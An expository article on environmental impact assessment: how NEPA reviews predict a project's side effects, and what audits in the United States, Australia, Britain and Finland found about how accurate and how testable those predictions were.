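# What environmental impact assessment shows about predicting side effects before acting

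## What an impact assessment must predict, and how a prediction is checked

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is the legally required process of predicting the environmental effects of a project, such as a dam, highway, mine or forest management plan, before a public authority approves it. The developer or the approving agency estimates how the project would affect water, air, wildlife and the people nearby, compares it with other ways of meeting the same need, and publishes the result. Most of these effects are side effects, meaning they are not part of the project's purpose. For example, a dam built for power or water also changes the temperature of the river below it.

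The practice began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1, 1970. Its aims include using the environment without "undesirable and unintended consequences", and Congress attached one concrete duty to them. Under the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1970), a federal agency proposing a law or another major action that would significantly affect the environment had to write "a detailed statement" on five matters:

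- the environmental impact of the action
- the adverse effects that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead
- the alternatives
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity
- any irreversible commitment of resources

The agency had to consult other federal agencies with relevant legal powers or expertise, then release the statement and their comments to the public. The act is five pages long and did not require an agency to return to a finished project and compare it with the statement. The US Environmental Protection Agency counted 10,475 impact statements by 75 agencies in the first decade.

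Other governments soon copied the procedure. Lynton Caldwell, the scholar most often credited with crafting NEPA, judged that it has probably had more international influence than any other American law (reported in Porter and Fittipaldi, 1998, *Environmental Methods Review*). Wikipedia's *National Environmental Policy Act* says more than 100 countries have policies modeled on the act, a figure best treated as rough. National rules differ, but the order of work is much the same everywhere.

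### Deciding whether a project needs an assessment

Practitioners call this step screening. In the United States, an agency first decides whether NEPA applies. The U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, as amended to July 2025, defines a "major Federal action" as one under substantial federal control and responsibility. Private projects with minimal federal money or involvement therefore usually fall outside NEPA review, as do decisions in which the agency has no legal discretion to consider the environment. Every other action gets one of three levels of review.

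| Level of review | When an agency uses it | Page limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a class that normally has no significant effect | None in the act | None in the act |
| Environmental assessment (the shorter review) | The agency foresees no significant effect, or does not know whether the effect is significant | 75 | 1 year |
| Environmental impact statement (the full review) | The agency can reasonably foresee a significant effect | 150, or 300 for extraordinary complexity | 2 years |

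Categorical exclusions are the most commonly used level of review, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions*. Congress did not define them in the statute until 2023. An exclusion rests on a prediction about a whole class of actions, and nobody writes a separate forecast for each one. To test the prediction, someone would have to sample the excluded actions afterwards and measure their effects.

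At the end of the shorter review, the agency either decides that it must write a full statement or issues a finding of no significant impact. That finding is also a prediction, and a fairly strong one, because it covers every effect of the action.

Citations and appendices don't count toward the page limits, and an agency can extend a deadline after consulting the applicant. A developer that pays 125 percent of the expected cost of the review gets a limit of 180 days for the shorter review and one year for the full statement. The developer may also write the document, including its forecasts, even though it has the most to gain from approval. The agency must then supervise the work, evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents.

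These rules are changing. For decades the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that NEPA created, issued regulations for all agencies. It removed them through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026, according to its *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking*. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and the law firm Venable (2026) notes that some agencies labeled theirs nonbinding guidance. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which gives agencies until June 1, 2027 to rewrite those procedures again (Joule Post, *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days*, 2026). The Senate's version, as Johansson (2026) described it in *BAAJA and NEPA*, narrowed the definition of a major federal action and added categorical exclusions, such as those for certain gas pipeline activities, geothermal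 tests and small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. As a result, more actions will probably go ahead without an individual forecast.

### From the choice of effects to the decision

Once a project needs a review, the agency chooses which effects to study, a step called scoping. The notice announcing a full statement must invite the public to comment on alternatives and impacts and to send in relevant studies. The 1970 act referred simply to "the environmental impact". The 2023 amendments limited the duty to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA) Amendments to NEPA*. *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026) reports that the 2026 bill went further, directing agencies to consider only effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project and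 to leave out those they deem speculative or separated from it by time or place. Scoping matters for accuracy because an agency makes no prediction about an effect it leaves out, and an auditor who checks only the written predictions will miss the omission.

The assessors then establish the baseline, the state of the environment before the project. A single count of fish or birds is a poor baseline because wild populations rise and fall on their own, so the record has to be long enough to show this variation. The U.S. Congress requires agencies to do new scientific research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. Many baselines therefore depend on existing records.

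The next step is prediction, and there is no standard way to do it. In the survey edited by Porter and Fittipaldi, Larry Canter compared 22 types of method across seven assessment tasks and found that the simpler methods had generally been more useful. One simple method, which the US Army uses to forecast economic effects, treats a region's exports as the source of its other jobs. Suppose a region has 10,000 jobs, and 4,000 of them depend on money from outside. Each of those 4,000 jobs then supports 2.5 jobs, including itself. If a military base with 400 such jobs closes, the method predicts a loss of 1,000 jobs. The arithmetic is easy to follow and to check later, but it assumes that the ratio stays constant after the closure, which may not be true.

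Assessors must also judge whether each predicted effect is significant, which depends partly on values. Two biologists can agree that a road will destroy five hectares of wetland but disagree about whether that is a serious loss. In the United States, this judgment determines which level of review the law requires.

For the harms that matter, the developer or agency proposes mitigation, a measure to prevent, reduce or repair the damage. Each proposal predicts both that somebody will carry out the measure and that it will work. The second prediction can be wrong even when the first is right, for example if a developer plants all the trees it promised but the birds still disappear.

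The agency publishes its draft analysis and takes comments from the public and other agencies. Comments can expose a missing effect or a weak assumption while there is still time to change the plan. Joule Post reports that under the December 2026 law, only parties that commented can sue over the review.

The decision on a project follows the assessment and is separate from it. Finishing a NEPA review neither grants nor denies approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. Other laws generally govern the permit, so an agency may approve a project even when it predicts serious harm.

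The last step is follow-up, which means monitoring the effects after approval and acting on the results. Anne Shepherd, also writing in the 1998 survey, wrote that follow-up turns assessment from a one-time statement into a continuing process, and found that it was not well established. She distinguished between monitoring the baseline, the project's effects, and the developer's compliance with its promises. An auditor needs the first two to test a forecast of harm, and can learn from compliance records only whether the developer kept its promises.

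### What a testable prediction contains

A prediction audit compares the forecasts in an assessment with what happened after the project went ahead, which is possible only if the forecasts are specific enough to be wrong. The auditor extracts each forecast, looks for measurements from before and after construction, and checks whether the direction, size and timing of the change match the forecast. A careful auditor also looks for effects that nobody forecast.

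The literature on assessment methods describes an ideal prediction by six features: a number, an appropriate unit of measurement, the population or resource affected, the date of the effect, an explicit statement of its significance, and its probability. Consider an invented sentence of a familiar kind:

> The reservoir may have some effect on trout downstream.

No count of trout could ever contradict this. If the fish vanish, the sentence is true, and if nothing happens, the word "may" protects it. A version with all six features would read:

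> By the third September after the reservoir fills, the number of adult brown trout in the 10 kilometers of river below the dam will fall by 20 to 40 percent from the baseline of 400 per kilometer. This loss is significant, because the count normally varies by no more than 15 percent from year to year. The probability of a fall in this range is 80 percent.

A biologist can now check the forecast by counting the fish at the place and in the month it specifies. The result agrees with the forecast only if it is between 240 and 320 fish per kilometer. Because the forecast includes a date, no one can defend it after a different result by saying that the effect has yet to arrive. The range also has to be narrow enough to be useful. A forecast of a fall between 0 and 100 percent would be almost useless to officials, even though it includes numbers.

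Probability is harder to check than the other features. A single outcome cannot refute an 80 percent forecast, because such forecasts should fail one time in five. An auditor has to collect many 80 percent forecasts and see whether about four in five came true. This method barely works for rare accidents. If assessors give a spill a 1 percent chance and no spill occurs, the outcome fits their estimate, but it fits an estimate of 10 percent almost as well.

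Not every useful forecast needs all six features. A promise to build a fish ladder by a certain date needs no probability, since an inspector can see whether the ladder is there. A warning that a highway will cut a village off from its school is clear enough to act on without a unit of measurement. But leaving these features out weakens forecasts of most physical and biological effects, and real assessments often lack them. Ralf Buckley and Jan Warnken examined Australian tourist developments from 1979 to 1993. According to Porter and Fittipaldi's summary, they found that testable predictions were rare and that the baseline studies were too sketchy to test impacts against.

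### Why audits are difficult even when the prediction is clear

Suppose the biologist returns in the third September and counts 280 trout per kilometer, a fall of 30 percent that matches the forecast exactly. A drought or a disease might have killed some of the fish even without the dam. The dam's effect is the difference between this count and what the count would have been in the same river that year without the dam, which nobody can observe.

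The usual remedy is a comparison site. If trout in a similar river with no dam fell by 20 percent over the same years, the best guess is that trout in the dammed river would have fallen from 400 to 320 per kilometer without the project. On that estimate, the dam caused a loss of 40 fish per kilometer, and the other 80 would have been lost anyway. If the assessors meant that the dam itself would cause a fall of 20 to 40 percent, they were wrong, even though the total fall was in the middle of their range. This method assumes that the two rivers would otherwise have changed in step, which a long baseline can make plausible but cannot prove. Without a comparison site, an auditor can extend the earlier trend forward, but this method is weaker because it misses anything new that happened at the same time as the project.

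NEPA partly addresses this problem. A full statement must discuss alternatives, including taking no action. If an agency described in numbers what would happen without the project, a later auditor could compare the actual results with that description. But the description is also a forecast, and nobody can check it directly once the project goes ahead.

Often the auditor has no usable data. The agency may have stopped measuring when construction ended, or changed its sampling sites halfway through. The baseline may also be missing, and if nobody recorded it before construction, it usually can't be recovered. These gaps are unlikely to be random. Governments routinely count jobs, traffic and school enrollment for other reasons, but few people monitor animals such as salamanders. An audit that relies on existing records will therefore tend to cover the effects that are easy to measure, and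 its overall accuracy score may be a poor guide to how well the other effects were predicted.

Auditors can study only projects that were built, which can distort their results even when the assessors have no bias. Imagine 100 projects, each of which would do 10 units of harm. The assessors predict 5 units for half of them and 15 for the other half, so their errors cancel out. If officials approve only the projects with the low forecast, auditors can check only those 50 and will find that every forecast was too low.

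The real filter is weaker than this, at least in the United States, where an agency does not have to refuse a project that is forecast to cause serious harm. Developers sometimes withdraw or redesign a project in response to an assessment, and a redesign can also mislead an auditor. If engineers respond to the trout forecast by releasing colder water from deeper in the reservoir, and the trout survive, the original prediction will look like a false alarm. An auditor has to find out which design the forecast described before counting the forecast as an error.

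## The audit of 29 American impact statements

In the early 1980s the political scientists Paul Culhane and H. Paul Friesema, with J. A. Beecher, audited the predictions in 29 American impact statements. The projects included a dam, a uranium plant, a national park plan and a suburban housing development. Culhane reported the results in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), the proceedings of a 1985 conference in Banff. *Forecasts And Environmental Decision Making* (Culhane 1987) describes the audit at book length.

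Auditors with a fixed budget have to choose between studying one project in depth and studying many in less detail. At the Columbia power station in Wisconsin, university scientists designed their own monitoring and started it before the plant was complete. Culhane's team relied on records that agencies and local governments already kept, so it could cover many kinds of effect at moderate cost.

The team drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, and found out whether and when each project had gone ahead. It then picked 29 for fieldwork, but not at random. The team wanted similar numbers of water, public land, highway, urban and energy projects, grouped in ten geographic clusters to reduce travel. It preferred projects that had gone ahead before 1979, which would have about five years of results, and statements written from 1975 onward, when most agencies had become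 used to the procedure. The 29 are a fairly broad sample of federal projects from one period, but their percentages are not exact figures for all impact statements.

The researchers marked every passage in the 29 final statements that described a future consequence of the project. They found 1,105 predictions, an average of 38 per statement, and coded each on twelve points. The coders disagreed on 3.4 percent of the codes, but when one investigator later recoded some of the predictions independently, the disagreement was 11.5 percent. Culhane thought the true reliability was probably between 90 and 95 percent.

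For the fieldwork, the teams looked for at least one prediction per statement in each of seven categories: physical, biological, economic and social effects, mitigation measures, project objectives, and controversial effects. They rated 239 effects. They also interviewed 120 people who knew the projects, partly to learn about effects that nobody had predicted. The teams used a prediction with an obvious outcome only when they had no better one in its category, so the 239 were probably easier to test than the other predictions.

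### How vague the predictions were

Most of the 1,105 predictions fell well short of the six-feature ideal. Of these predictions, 720 (65 percent) were entirely in words. Another 123 predicted no effect, which an auditor can treat as a forecast of zero change. Only 262, just under a quarter, contained a number, and only 21 of those described a trend over time. More than half had no unit of measurement. Eleven referred to "environmental impacts" without indicating which ones.

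Only one of the 1,105 predictions came with a numerical probability. In most of the others, the verb was the only sign of the writer's confidence. Fifty-eight percent used "will" or an equivalent, and 29 percent used "may" or "could". The writers were more willing to state an effect's significance when the news was good, calling 285 effects insignificant and only 40 of high or moderate significance.

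About a fifth of the verbal predictions were promises of mitigation, which did not need a number. But Culhane's team also counted the weak features of each prediction, such as a missing unit or an unclear direction of change, and only 14 percent of the predictions had none.

Later work suggests the problem persisted. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, wrote that specialists relied heavily on professional judgment and often made predictions too vague to validate. They based this partly on Culhane's research, so it is not independent confirmation. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 68 statements from seven countries, most begun between 2012 and 2015. It found mitigation promises hedged with phrases such as "where feasible" and "to the extent possible". The statements overwhelmingly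 relied on professional judgment to decide which effects were significant, and they explained little of the reasoning. Singh and colleagues did not repeat Culhane's coding, so the two studies can't show whether predictions have become more or less vague since the 1970s.

### Three predictions and their outcomes

The team had planned to analyze all the outcomes in a single statistical model, comparing the trend before each project with the trend after it. The model required at least two measurements from before the project and two predicted values for afterward, which the impact statements rarely included. The 239 effects also came in 53 different units. The researchers gave up on the model and rated each case by judgment. They judged first whether the effect went in the predicted direction, then how closely it matched the prediction, and then whether the outcome was better or worse than the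 agency had expected.

The teams had adequate numerical data for 53 percent of the 239 effects, and relied on interviews, documents or a yes-or-no check for the others. They found only nine numerical data sets on biological effects. Culhane also reported that the teams found no adequate information on 29 percent of the effects they looked for, apparently including some that they then dropped.

Paint Creek in Ohio was one of the successes. The US Army Corps of Engineers predicted that the reservoir behind its new dam would separate into layers in warm months. The warm upper layer would be 10 to 20 feet deep, and the cold water at the bottom would contain no oxygen. From 1975 the Corps measured temperature and dissolved oxygen about once a month, every few feet down, so the auditors could work out where the layers lay. The upper layer was usually closer to 10 feet deep than 20, and the bottom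 water had almost no oxygen in summer. The auditors rated the prediction "close". It was fairly easy to make, since the condition is common in warm-water reservoirs. It was also incomplete, because the water without oxygen often reached 10 feet or more above the bottom layer.

The auditors had more trouble judging a forecast for Shepard Park, a development of mostly high-rise and mid-rise housing in St. Paul, Minnesota. In its 1977 statement, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) noted that school enrollment was falling and predicted that the school system "has sufficient capacity to handle additional students". Enrollment kept falling across the city but leveled off at the local school in 1978, before anyone had moved into the new buildings. The apartments were either expensive units with few children or housing for the elderly. The local school had about 300 pupils in 1977–78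 and had once had almost 600, so the prediction would have fit any outcome from a decline to a near doubling of enrollment. The auditors classified the outcome as within the range of a vague forecast.

HUD made a much bolder prediction about Newington Forest, a subdivision in the Virginia suburbs of Washington, just north of a firing range belonging to a prison and police academy. HUD wrote that "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 a group of military police hit several houses and yards with a few dozen stray bullets. A federal court issued an injunction against the corrections department that ran the prison. The auditors rated the prediction "inconsistent" with the outcome.

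The shooting took place just before the team's field trip. If the researchers had come a few months earlier, they would have had no reason to rate the prediction wrong. Other predictions of "no effect" may have passed the audit only by luck.

In Environment Canada's volume, Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee chose four American energy projects that had already had accidents and compared the damage with the earlier assessments. At an oil storage site in West Hackberry, Louisiana, the Department of Energy had expected any fire to be localized. In 1978 an accident there released 72,000 barrels of oil, started a six-day fire and killed a worker. Hunsaker and Lee judged that the department had grossly underestimated the size of such a spill.

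The regulator's estimate for the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was much closer. The regulator had predicted that a large loss of coolant would give people within 50 miles a combined radiation dose of about 1,100 person-rem. After the 1979 accident, various groups estimated the actual dose at between 300 and 3,500 person-rem, with an average of 1,900. But the regulator had not described the chain of stuck valves and operator errors that caused the accident, so the agreement was partly luck.

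The assessors of the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline expected spilled oil to kill the plants it covered, but some vegetation grew back at two of the three spill sites. They did not foresee that cleanup workers would trample the oily soil, which in one case did at least as much damage as the oil. Hunsaker and Lee selected projects because something had gone wrong, so their cases show how assessors misjudge accidents but not how often they do.

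### Why the predictions were both "not inaccurate" and mostly not accurate

Culhane's classification of the 239 effects falls into four bands:

| Auditors' verdict | Effects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the prediction, or complicated but arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Compatible with a prediction that was vague, obvious or of no effect, or too early to judge | 85 | 36% |
| Doubtful or partly wrong, often about the size of the effect | 65 | 27% |
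| Inconsistent with the prediction, or a harm that the agency missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

The top band contains 65 effects rated "close", and the next band contains 64 that fell within the range of a vague prediction. The bottom band contains 15 rated "inconsistent".

Culhane concluded that the predictions were "not inaccurate", although only about a third of them were tolerably accurate. The double negative was deliberate, because very few predictions were demonstrably wrong but the auditors could not show that most were right. The auditors took on the burden of proving a prediction inaccurate, so doubtful cases tended to get the milder verdict. For example, they put four effects that had not happened yet in the second band.

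Leaving out the second band reduces the influence of vagueness. Of the remaining 154 effects, 69 (45 percent) matched their predictions. This figure is rough because the third band includes 18 cases in which an agency had predicted an effect but the data were too noisy or continuous to reveal one. It is still a much worse record than the 8 percent in the bottom band would suggest.

The interviews turned up only three effects that no one had anticipated, and two of those were minor and beneficial. The third was harmful. Dredging in the harbor at Tacoma, Washington, stirred up toxic substances in sediment that was not known to be toxic until studies done after the impact statement. The true count could be higher, because the interviews, which averaged four per project, could bring out only what people had noticed and could easily miss a pollutant that nobody was measuring. The agencies had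 also badly understated five other effects, four of them harmful. In one case the Corps had flatly denied an effect that the Environmental Protection Agency correctly predicted in its comments.

The researchers scored each band from 4 at the top to 1 at the bottom, with some adjustments, and the overall average was 2.80. Social predictions averaged 3.00, while physical and biological ones were near the overall average. Economic predictions averaged 2.51, and only 9 of the 65 were "close". They overstated effects more often than they understated them. Nine economic effects were smaller than predicted, five were larger, and in another eleven cases the predicted effect was not visible. The difference in average scores is modest given how widely individual scores varied, but it fits the common suspicion that agencies overstate the economic case for their projects.

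On the Weymouth-Fore and Town rivers, near Boston, for example, the Corps justified deepening the channel by predicting that it would let deeper-draft tankers carry the same tonnage in fewer trips. Before the work, 30 to 50 ships a year arrived with a draft of at least 30 feet. Between 1978 and 1981, after the work, only 15 to 25 a year did. The channel had been deepened as planned, but the economists had assumed that the power station that received most of the deep tankers would stay open. It closed at about the same time, and the remaining fuel terminals were upriver, where large ships had difficulty going.

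Controversial predictions had the lowest average, 2.29, and none was rated "close". They matter more than their number might suggest, because the public and other agencies are most likely to want reliable forecasts of controversial effects. Culhane did not establish why these predictions scored low. An effect may attract controversy because it is hard to predict, or an agency facing opposition may have more reason to slant its forecast.

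Promises of mitigation scored highest. The 35 in the sample averaged 3.28, and 22 were rated "close". For the same channel project, the Corps promised to keep ground vibration from blasting to 0.5 inches per second at the nearest building on shore, because petroleum tanks were nearby. Over 36 days of blasting, only three readings exceeded 0.23, including one of 0.53, which the auditors rounded down. For comparison, the contractor recorded 0.52 when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor in the same house. An agency controls whether it keeps such a promise, so a high score is less impressive than it would be for a forecast about fish or shipping.

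### Is a wrong number better than a vague sentence?

Peter Duinker, a specialist in forecasting environmental effects, argued in the same Environment Canada volume that forecasts are "better quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable". Officials receive costs and revenues as numbers, and Duinker thought they would pay more attention to an environmental effect if they could compare it directly with those figures. He also argued that forecasters improve by finding their errors, which are much harder to detect in a forecast such as "worse for deer".

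His main example was logging in New Brunswick. Officials there believed deer needed mature spruce and fir stands for shelter in winter, so they required logging companies to keep 60 to 70 percent of each wintering area under cover and limit each cut to 10 hectares. The companies could calculate how much timber and revenue they would lose under these rules. Nobody had calculated how many deer the rules would produce, so nobody knew whether the deer benefited. The companies usually did only what the rules required.

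Duinker proposed a model that would predict the habitat each logging plan would leave and the number of deer that habitat would support, allowing for hunting and predators. Officials could then see how much timber they would give up for a given increase in deer, and might find a plan that produced more deer without giving up more timber. Researchers would count the deer afterward. If the count differed from the forecast, they would have a reason to reconsider whether deer need the shelter. Duinker wrote that the researchers would have to be "lucky enough" to find a considerable error.

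Culhane rejected this standard. He thought Congress created impact statements to make agencies think about consequences, give their overseers alternatives, and expose proposals to criticism, not to supply auditors with convenient data. He considered the Shepard Park prediction perfectly sensible, even though it was maddening to audit.

Friesema and Culhane (1976) had made a version of this case a decade earlier in *Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process*. They argued that people should judge NEPA by the quality of agencies' decisions, not of their documents, which they thought were poor. For a scenic road in New Mexico, one agency had estimated the economic benefits partly from a mail survey with a 5 percent response rate. It had also multiplied a tourist's typical daily spending by the number of tourists the road could carry. But from about 100 reviews they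 had taken part in, mainly as outside commenters, Friesema and Culhane estimated that agencies changed roughly half of the decisions to some degree.

That estimate is weak evidence. Friesema and Culhane were judging their own influence, counted any alteration, and had no comparison group of projects without comments. Delay also accounted for some of the effect. The New Mexico road was abandoned after inflation raised its cost and the state refused to cover the increase. Still, the individual cases are convincing examples of how a poor document can lead to a different decision. In Idaho, the Soil Conservation Service ignored comments that a watershed project would leave too little water in a trout stream. Another agency, whose permit the project needed, took the comments seriously and required protection for the trout. The sponsors then canceled the project.

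Paint Creek supports Culhane's side in a different way. The Corps began building the dam before 1970 and filed the final impact statement shortly before finishing construction in 1974. The statement's prediction about oxygen was good, but it came far too late to affect the decision to build. Ortolano and Shepherd say late assessment is a common problem and the reason assessments lead to mitigation more often than to changes in a project's size or location.

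Duinker overstated his case on testing. HUD's prediction about the firing range contained no number, but a few dozen bullets were enough to show it was wrong. Even the Shepard Park prediction ruled out an influx of pupils larger than the schools could hold. That was enough for a planner who only had to decide whether the city needed another school. But a vague prediction is not much help when a decision depends on how large an effect will be. The Shepard Park prediction would not have been enough for someone choosing between two developments that would both fill the schools, and the New Brunswick officials faced a choice of that kind.

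Friesema and Culhane's own experience also gives some support for using numbers in impact statements. In the assessment of a California ski area, the Forest Service made an arithmetic error that overstated demand by 600 percent. Culhane could point this out because the agency had shown its calculation. Friesema and Culhane complained that agencies usually omitted the basis for their figures, making them difficult or impossible to evaluate. They also advised commenters that a detailed technical critique would be far more effective than a statement of preference. Such a critique is easier to write when the agency has made a specific claim.

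A wrong number is useful only if somebody discovers that it is wrong. Duinker believed that credible deer forecasts were possible but did not present one, and nobody could have learned from such forecasts without counting the deer. Culhane's team had only nine numerical data sets on biological effects, so it could not have checked many wildlife forecasts against measurements, however precise the forecasts were. An unchecked number can also do harm, as the tourism estimate in New Mexico did by making a weak case for a road look like a calculation. Culhane conceded that agencies cannot improve their predictions if they have little information about the results of their projects. Duinker agreed, and this point seems more important than their disagreement about wording.

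Agencies also have a reason to avoid the kind of error that Duinker wanted. Karkkainen argues in *Toward a smarter NEPA* that predictions are inevitably inexact and open to challenge. Agencies often produce long, expensive and uninformative documents to protect themselves against lawsuits. A precise forecast would mostly help the people who write the next impact statement, while the agency that publishes it bears the legal risk.

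There is little sign that American agencies have since routinely checked their predictions against outcomes. *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a research proposal that the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials lists as archived, describes information on the accuracy of NEPA predictions as limited or nonexistent. It calls for a study of transportation projects, to be completed in less than a year at a cost of between $100,000 and $249,000.

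## Audits in Australia, Britain and Finland, and why their figures differ

Auditors outside the United States have reached seemingly conflicting results. Ralf Buckley's national audit of Australian impact statements, published in 1991, put the average accuracy of their predictions at 44 percent. In 2000, British auditors rated 79 percent of the predictions they could test as accurate or nearly so. Follow-up of new roads in Finland suggested that assessors there were usually right. The auditors counted different things, so these figures can't establish whether British assessors were better than Australian ones.

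### How far off the numbers were

Buckley kept only predictions that were numerical, testable and, in his judgment, critical, which excluded many vague statements. He compared each prediction with monitoring data and found an average accuracy of 44 percent, with a standard error of 5 points.

Buckley appears to have calculated the 44 percent average by dividing the smaller of two numbers, the predicted impact and the actual one, by the larger for each prediction, and then averaging the results. It is therefore not the share of predictions that came true. Suppose assessors predict that a new port will destroy 10 hectares of seagrass. The prediction scores 50 percent whether the port destroys 20 hectares or 5. A perfect prediction scores 100 percent. An average of 44 percent could come from many forecasts that were wrong by a factor of about two, or from a mixture of excellent and terrible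 ones.

Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (2000) reports that Buckley reviewed 181 statements and that a few predictions were wrong by a factor of more than 100. The article also suggests that officials would have done better by flipping a coin, but this misreads the measure, because a coin flip would be right half the time about whether seagrass will shrink but can't estimate how many hectares will be lost.

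The standard error gives a rough idea of how many predictions Buckley had. It equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. Scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation much above 50, so a standard error of 5 implies about 100 predictions at most. A more typical standard deviation of 30 to 35 would imply 36 to 49. The 181 statements therefore supplied fewer than one usable prediction each, on average.

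Buckley's most worrying result was that predictions were less accurate when the impact was worse than predicted. Accuracy averaged 33 percent in those cases, compared with 53 percent where the impact was as predicted or milder. A score of 33 percent corresponds to an impact three times as large as predicted. Since the overall average was 44 percent, these figures imply that about 45 percent of the predictions were too optimistic.

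The gap between 33 and 53 is a reason to suspect that assessors make their largest mistakes about the worst impacts, but it doesn't establish this. Buckley reported the gap as statistically significant, but it is slightly less than twice its standard error of about 11 points. The comparison is also uneven, because predictions that were exactly right could only fall in the group that averaged 53. If 30 percent of that group scored 100 and the rest averaged 33, the group's average would be 53 even if the errors in both groups were the same size on average.

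### The predictions nobody could check

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) conducted a much broader audit. They tried to check 865 predictions from 28 British projects that had received planning permission, using site visits, interviews and documents. They could audit 488, of which they judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They could not audit the other 377, mainly because there were no data, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the timing of the effect prevented it.

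The headline depends on what happens to those 377:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate, out of predictions the auditors could test | 383 ÷ 488 = 79% (rounded up from 78.5%) |
| Accurate or nearly accurate, out of all predictions | 383 ÷ 865 = 44% |
| The same, if every untestable prediction was in fact right | 760 ÷ 865 = 88% |

The 44 percent in the second row matches Buckley's average only by coincidence. Buckley's average measures how close numerical forecasts came to the outcome, while the figure in the table is the share of all forecasts that auditors could show to be roughly right.

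Which British figure is better depends on the question. Someone comparing forecasting methods would want the 79 percent, because missing data are not the method's fault. An official about to rely on a new impact statement should pay more attention to the 44 percent, because the official can't tell in advance which predictions can later be confirmed. The 88 percent is an upper limit that the true figure is very unlikely to reach. Some of the 377 predictions were probably right and only lacked data, but others were too vague to count as right or wrong.

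Buckley and Warnken studied 170 impact statements for Australian tourist developments, according to Porter and Fittipaldi's survey. Construction went ahead on 76 of the developments, and only 17 of those were monitored. In almost half the cases, the spatial layout of the monitoring changed partway through. This left 17 individual predictions that could be tested. Seven were accurate, six overstated the impact and four understated it. Poor engineering design and faulty models of how nutrients move through water caused most of the errors.

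Seven out of 17 is 41 percent, about half the British rate. But with so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 65 percent. Developers did the most detailed monitoring at four projects in or near the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, so these predictions are weak evidence about an ordinary golf resort.

Neither British percentage includes effects that assessors failed to mention. Wood and colleagues found only six of these in 28 projects. But when Buckley audited 23 Australian mining projects, which the mineral industry and environmental groups had chosen jointly, he found many impacts that nobody had predicted. Mines may produce more unpredicted impacts than the projects in the British sample. The auditors may also have differed in how hard they looked, or in how much an impact had to matter before they counted it.

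### When getting the direction right is enough

Between 1994 and the end of 2007, Finland's Road Administration managed 50 road projects that required an assessment. Planners completed impact statements for 46 of them, and 43 of those statements proposed some follow-up. By 2008 only 13 of the roads were at least partly open, and follow-up had begun on seven. Researchers examined these seven and an earlier pilot project. They chose roads because the agency had a separate legal duty to monitor its projects, so they expected to find good practice there if anywhere.

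The agency, its consultants and other local bodies had counted nesting birds, followed moose by their tracks, sampled groundwater and moved endangered plants to new sites to see whether they survived. But the follow-up reports rarely compared the results with the original predictions, so the researchers had to make the comparison themselves. Most of the predictions indicated only whether an effect would be good or bad.

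The assessors did well on that easier test, usually predicting the right direction for the effects that somebody followed up. But in one project they expected the local community to suffer, and its experience was positive. Some other harms they predicted did not appear, including damage to the landscape along one road. They predicted that certain effects of the Raippaluoto project would be both negative and positive. The follow-up found them positive, but it is hard to see what result would have contradicted the forecast.

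A high score for direction may require little skill. If nine out of ten effects of new roads on their neighbors are harmful, someone who always predicts "negative" will be right 90 percent of the time. The researchers did not compare the assessors with such a simple rule. Their finding does show that the impact statements were not misleading about the general character of the effects. That can help a resident decide whether to object, but it is little help to an engineer choosing the height of a noise barrier.

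Monitoring that stops early can distort even this kind of score. Ecological research on the road between Koskenkylä and Loviisa ended in 2001, when its funding ran out after six years. Lack of money also prevented planned further follow-up in two of the eight projects. A harm that takes a decade to develop would appear in such records as no harm. Unusually, follow-up of endangered flying squirrels along another road was due to continue until at least 2029.

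An even more generous method is to score an impact statement's list of the species at a site. *A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component* does this for Olympic Dam, a large Australian mine, using ten years of wildlife monitoring. The statement had confirmed or predicted more than 95 percent of the amphibian, reptile and bird species that biologists later recorded there, but it did less well on mammals. This is a fair test of how well the assessors knew the local animals, but it does not test whether they predicted the mine's effect on them. It also rewards long lists, because a species that was predicted but never recorded does not lower the score.

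### Keeping promises and repairing mistakes

Some researchers doubt that accuracy is the right thing to measure. Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, pointed out that assessors could correctly predict minor, reversible impacts and overlook a major, permanent one. If they predicted twelve minor impacts and missed one major one, they would score 92 percent. Morrison-Saunders therefore audited six projects in Western Australia by asking what happened to the environment and what the managers did about it.

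Of the 75 actual impacts the audit recorded, assessors had predicted 57 percent accurately and 29 percent inaccurately. The other 14 percent were unexpected. These are percentages of the impacts that occurred, so unexpected impacts lower the accuracy rate, unlike in the British calculation. There were about ten unexpected impacts in six projects, compared with six in 28 British projects.

The managers did much better than the forecasters. They carried out 92 percent of 284 planned measures as intended. They also responded to 28 of the 31 impacts that needed a response, including 18 that the forecasters had predicted wrongly or not at all.

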